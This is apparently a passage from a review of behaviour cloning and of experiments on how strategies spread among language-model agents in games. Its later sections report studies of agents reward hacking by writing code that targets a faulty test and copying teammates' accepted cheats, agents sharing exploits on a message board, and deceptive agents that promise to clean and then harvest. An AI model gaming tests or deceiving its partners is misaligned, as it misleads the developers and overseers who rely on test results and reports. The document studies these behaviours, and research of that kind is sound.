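| MAIL-BRO | An expert to query and a best-response oracle | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times as much |
| MURMAIL | An expert to query | 1/ε⁸ | 256 times as much |
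| MAIL-WARM | An expert to query | 1/ε² | 4 times as much |

These are upper bounds, and they leave out other factors that may be large. The bound for MAIL-WARM, for example, also grows with the cube of the number of states and the seventh power of the number of rounds. Recordings may still be the better choice when they cover the game well. In tests by Freihaut and colleagues, cloning could outperform MURMAIL when the coefficient was finite, but failed when it was infinite.

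If good features are available, the amount of data needed can depend on the number of features rather than the number of states. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* gives a querying algorithm with this property. A neural-network version clearly outperformed behaviour cloning at Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4.

### Repeated generations

All these theorems cover a single generation of cloning, from demonstrators at an equilibrium. They do not apply directly to a second generation, because its demonstrators are clones and may be far from equilibrium. Any claim about many generations is therefore an inference. The calculations below extend the tit-for-tat example.

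Under plain cloning with exact tables, the damage would not grow. The clones cooperate with one another and produce the same recordings as the original agents, so every later generation has the same Nash gap of 3.4. No one could repair the damage from those recordings alone. A developer who had kept the original agents could query them about states they never reached in play, since they are programs that can respond to any state. A later clone would return only the arbitrary default for those states.

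Suppose that unconditional defectors make up 1 per cent of the population and the developer copies each agent's whole strategy in proportion to its payoff. Among tit-for-tat players, the defectors' share would more than halve each generation. Among the clones, it would grow by about 7 per cent a generation at first and reach half the population after about 50 generations. The average payoff in that population would eventually fall from 30 to 10.

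The result is different if the developer refits the clones' individual moves, weighting each by the payoffs that followed it. The recordings now include replies to defection because defectors are present. Against an unconditional defector, a clone that cooperates earns nothing in that round and can expect 9(1 − q) afterwards, while the average over both replies is 10(1 − q). Payoff weighting therefore multiplies q by 0.9 each generation. After two generations, q is 0.405 and permanent defection earns only 28.6. After seven, alternating no longer gives an advantage either.

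The clones would thus learn to retaliate again, given enough games against defectors. But retaliation could drive the defectors out, and fresh recordings would then no longer contain replies to defection. An exact table would go back to a q of one half and let defectors in again. This would resemble the cycles that García and van Veelen describe, with missing data in place of neutral drift. Keeping the recordings from earlier generations could prevent this.

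Filtering could stop the clones from learning to retaliate. A clone never averages more than 1 per round against an unconditional defector, so a filter that keeps only players who averaged at least 2 would discard all the clones' replies to the defector. The same filter would keep most of the defector's moves, because the defector averages about 3.2. The next generation would then train on examples of how to exploit a clone but not how to respond to a defector.

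## What experiments with populations of AI agents show

The generations of clones described in the previous section exist only as calculations. But researchers have run many experiments with populations of language-model agents, and some are relevant to the assumptions behind the replicator equation. In one group of studies, agents play real games but the researchers simulate the copying. In another, agents see what other agents have done and decide for themselves whether to copy it.

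### Measured payoffs, assumed copying

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents write programs that could read their opponent's code before playing. Every agent used Kimi-K2, with one of three instructions: maximise your payoff, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or use deception where it helps. They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the previous section, and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid and a player loses 2 points whenever the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. Each pairing had ten runs of ten rounds, and the agents could rewrite their programs between rounds.

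Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoff for each pairing in a table and applied the replicator equation to it. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over whatever the starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix, as in the Stag Hunt.

Such predictions can depend on very small payoff differences. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, used the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs with neutral, benevolent and deceptive versions of the model Gemma-3-12B. Each game lasted 30 rounds, and a tenth of all moves flipped at random. In half the games, agents could also send each other messages. The average payoffs per round in their published table, which fits their results with messages, were:

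| | against neutral | against deceptive | against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Benevolent agents earn the most against every type of opponent, so under the replicator equation they take over. Neutral agents disappear completely, even though benevolent agents earn only 0.01 more against a neutral opponent than neutral agents do. The takeover also makes the population poorer, because two neutral agents earn 2.33 each and two benevolent ones earn 1.90.

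With only 15 games per pairing, 0.01 could easily arise by chance, so Tirapongprasert and colleagues resampled their games 2,000 times and recalculated the dynamics. With messages, an all-benevolent population was stable in 70 per cent of the resamples. Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86 per cent and an all-deceptive one in 26 per cent.

They did not apply the replicator equation to their second game, in which four agents either harvest apples or clean up the waste that reduces the harvest. But its payoffs favour deception. With messages, a deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round, while the others earned 1.38. Without messages, the figures were 3.76 and 2.14. The deceptive agent often promised to clean and then harvested, and the others could not exclude it from the harvest.

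### Hundreds of simulated users

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude, "Collective" or "Selfish". Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) wrote 512 programs for each attitude in each of three games. Users met in groups of 4 or 64 for 20 rounds. In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it, and the group shares double the total contributions equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes. In the third game, players extract a resource that can run out.

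After each generation, every user compared payoffs with another user chosen at random and copied that user's choice of model and attitude with a probability set by the Fermi rule. Each of the two choices also had a 0.25 per cent chance of mutating. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations and over 100 runs. Welfare is zero at the lowest total payoff possible in the game and 100 at the highest.

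| Game | Group size | Users with the Collective attitude | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65 |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4 |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57 |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23 |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91 |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15 |

If payoffs had no effect, mutation between the two attitudes would keep the average Collective share at 50 per cent. Two of the results for groups of four are fairly close to 50 per cent, so selection between attitudes was weak in those two cases. Selection was much stronger in groups of 64.

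Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups protect cooperation because some happen to consist entirely of Collective users, who then do very well. In the public goods game, the incentive to stop contributing also grows with group size. A player who stops gains 1 unit and loses 2/n, where n is the group size. If the others don't react, the net gain is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64.

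Payoffs were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the main setting of β = 1 kept the Fermi rule close to the replicator equation. A user copied an equally successful user half the time, and a more successful user 73 per cent of the time when the payoff gap was largest. Raising β to 4 generally reduced the Collective share further, while lowering it to 0.25 had the opposite effect. Poor outcomes were more likely in large groups at all three settings.

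Unlike in classical copying, a user who switched learned only the other user's model and attitude, then drew a random program from that category. Someone who copied a very successful user could therefore end up with a poor program.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found more cooperation when four newer models wrote strategies for the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The simulations used a Moran process, in which agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied, and each copy replaces another agent. Each population started with four aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral agents. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, the most common outcome over 500 runs was an all-cooperative population. The population ended up all aggressive in only 2 to 27 per cent of runs, compared with the 33 per cent expected from drift alone.

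The cooperative advantage largely disappeared when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves flipped at random. Between 52 and 77 per cent of runs then ended with every agent aggressive, compared with 67 per cent under drift.

Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the selection process or the size of the population explains the difference from Willis and colleagues' results. The choice of game probably matters too. In a two-player game, an agent can retaliate against the partner who defected. Willis and colleagues' agents see only how many others cooperated, so retaliation hurts everyone in the group.

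All four studies assume a copying rule and calculate its consequences, so none of them can test whether agents, users or developers follow it.

### Agents that decide what to copy

In He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, 16 agents search a grid of 101 by 101 cells for the highest payoff, 100. In each of 15 rounds, every agent sees all the earlier choices and payoffs of three neighbours, then picks a cell. The researchers compared the language model gpt-oss-120b with people in an earlier experiment and with Bayesian programs, which estimate the payoffs of untried cells from the results so far. They counted a choice as copying if it was within three cells of a neighbour's previous choice.

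| Agents | Copying rate | Correlation between an agent's copying rate and its payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, default prompt | 77% | 0.25 |
| Language model told to start at random | 86% | 0.42 |
| Bayesian programs | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 |
| People | 54% | 0.69 |

He and colleagues conclude that the language model mostly copied positions without much regard to payoffs. The evidence is indirect, because the correlation measures whether agents who copied more also earned more. A direct test would compare how often agents copied high earners and low earners. The default model's copying rate is also hard to interpret. The model started at the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 cases, so an agent that stayed there in the second round would count as copying its neighbours.

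That shared start lowered the agents' payoffs. Adding one sentence that told them to choose their first cell at random raised their average payoff by 9.4 points. Even then, the agents soon crowded together. By the last round, they were 2 to 3 cells apart on average, compared with 10 for people.

Agents can also copy good choices and still gain nothing as a population. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026), ten agents repeatedly choose among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. Before choosing, an agent may look at a peer's last choice and payoff, but the reasoning this requires uses part of a fixed budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. In 93 per cent of comparable cases, the option that agents using GPT-OSS-20B copied was better than the best one they had found themselves.

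Given equal resources, none of the three models tested did significantly better with access to peers than without it. The populations that could copy explored fewer options. Some agents used so many tokens deciding whom to observe that they had none left to make a choice. A simple algorithm did benefit from peers in the same task, so useful information was available.

Forcing agents to explore and reserving tokens for the final choice solved these problems, but neither produced a reliable advantage over solo learners given the same treatment. This result is more striking because the payoffs are fixed, so a good option does not become worse as more agents choose it, whereas Hawk does in Hawk-Dove.

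Jha and colleagues then let groups of five agents write, revise and copy instructions for answering questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, the five sets of instructions in use after 49 rounds of learning descended from an average of one early revision, compared with 4.8 when agents worked alone. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the figures were 2.3 and 5. Groups were not clearly more accurate than solo learners at the same cost with either model. In a variant where an algorithm chose whom to copy, choosing by past scores was not clearly better than choosing at random. They suggest that copying had already made the peers' scores nearly identical, which would leave little variation to select from.

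Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, compared payoff-based copying with how language models respond to reading about their peers' results. Ten agents harvest a renewable resource, may punish one another and vote on a shared norm. Rule-based agents copy the strategies of higher earners using a version of the Fermi rule. Language-model agents read a description of other agents' actions and outcomes and decide for themselves what to change.

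When the resource grew quickly, rule-based populations did best if they started with a mix of altruistic and selfish agents, because copying could spread whichever behaviour worked. Mixed populations of language models had no consistent advantage. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lack of explicit copying, so agents stuck to the norm they started with. Without voting, groups that saw their peers' results lasted 17.6 rounds on average, against 16.2 for groups that did not. Groups that voted but did not see peers' results lasted 27.1 rounds.

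### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, provides the most direct evidence on what makes agents copy. Across 17 preregistered experiments, about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code always failed this test, and agents could pass it only by writing code aimed at the test itself, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

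When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. When they could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent when they saw only honest work. Models varied greatly, however. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats remained visible, and 59 of 172 agents (34 per cent) still cheated after seeing one.

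Vaid also placed agents in 12 networks of 256, where each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

Warnings reduced cheating more than rejection did. In one experiment, a single unchallenged cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When one honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test and the rule, 12 agents cheated, and after two warnings, only 2 did. But when the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning.

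Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of agents that shared exploits on a message board. The agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that read it may have been unusually receptive. Vaid avoids this problem by controlling what each agent sees.

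### Payoffs, permission or conformity

The agents in these experiments copied the same cheat much more often when the record labelled it accepted than when the label was negative or missing. If acceptance counts as a payoff, they were responding to payoffs. But payoff-based copying does not easily explain why a third of agents copied cheats that a reviewer was rejecting almost every time.

Strict conformity, meaning a preference for whatever is most common, does not fit the results well either. One accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent, and three raised it only slightly more, to 94 per cent. In the networks, cheating spread while most agents were honest.

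Vaid favours the explanation that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission to cheat. When single agents were told in one sentence that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence, although neither group saw any cheating. Another explanation is that the cheat shows agents a method they would otherwise have had to invent. This would explain why they copied rejected cheats, but it can't be the full explanation, because showing single agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised cheating only from 4 to 12 of 60. Both explanations may be partly right.

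Permission also led agents to cheat in teams where nobody had cheated yet, which pure imitation cannot do. Failure had the same effect, with 14 per cent of agents cheating after they saw six honest teammates fail the test. In this respect, the agents' behaviour is closer to the innovative dynamics described earlier, in which agents adopt unused strategies that would benefit them, than to the replicator equation.

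The experiments also don't show whether switching is proportional to payoff differences. They have only two payoff levels, acceptance and rejection, which is too few to distinguish a straight line from a curve. They measure how often honest agents start cheating after seeing a cheat, but not how often cheaters become honest after seeing honest work. The replicator equation depends on the difference between these two flows.

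### Copying in context and copying by training

In all the experiments where agents chose what to copy, the models' weights stayed fixed. The agents copied in context, meaning they imitated something in the text they were reading. Behaviour cloning instead changes the weights through training.

A habit that an agent copies from text in its context can disappear when that text is removed. In Vaid's experiments, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, those rates were 39 and 32 per cent. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. A habit learned by behaviour cloning, by contrast, is stored in the weights and remains after the recordings are gone.

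A rejected cheat can still influence every agent that reads it, but a developer who clones only accepted work removes it from the training data. Accepted cheats are then the greater danger. Suppose 7 per cent of agents cheat on one of Vaid's problems and an automatic test decides what to accept. All the honest solutions fail, so the accepted recordings are all cheats, and a clone that fits them exactly would cheat every time on that problem. Cloning all the recordings, accepted or not, would keep the rate at 7 per cent on average, and a careful reviewer would exclude nearly all the cheats.

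The copying rates measured in context therefore can't be used to predict how fast a behaviour spreads through cloning. In context, the weight an agent gives to another's success depends on the model and the wording of the prompt, whereas in cloning the developer sets that weight by selecting and weighting the recordings.

A limited search found no experiment that repeatedly clones a population from its own play in a game and measures whether it converges. Existing experiments cover parts of this process. Corrêa and colleagues retrained models on their own successful solutions, but the tasks were single-player puzzles. Liu and Han retrained a population of models on shared text, but without payoffs. Willis and colleagues used a game and a population, but simulated the copying. In population-based training, programs copy a network's weights directly instead of training a new network to imitate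 its behaviour.

Such an experiment should measure the Nash gap as well as average payoffs, because the payoffs did not reveal the weakness of the tit-for-tat clones. A theoretical paper, *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026), gives a bound on how far a cloned policy can be from equilibrium in games with so many players that each responds only to the population as a whole. The bound is proportional to the cloning error, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the game, because small errors change the population, which alters later play.

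Hawk-Dove would be a simple first test. With 10,000 independent recordings, chance would shift the share of Hawks by only about half a percentage point, so one generation of payoff-weighted cloning could show whether the share among neural policies rises from 20 to 23.3 per cent, as predicted. Running many generations would show whether it settles at half.
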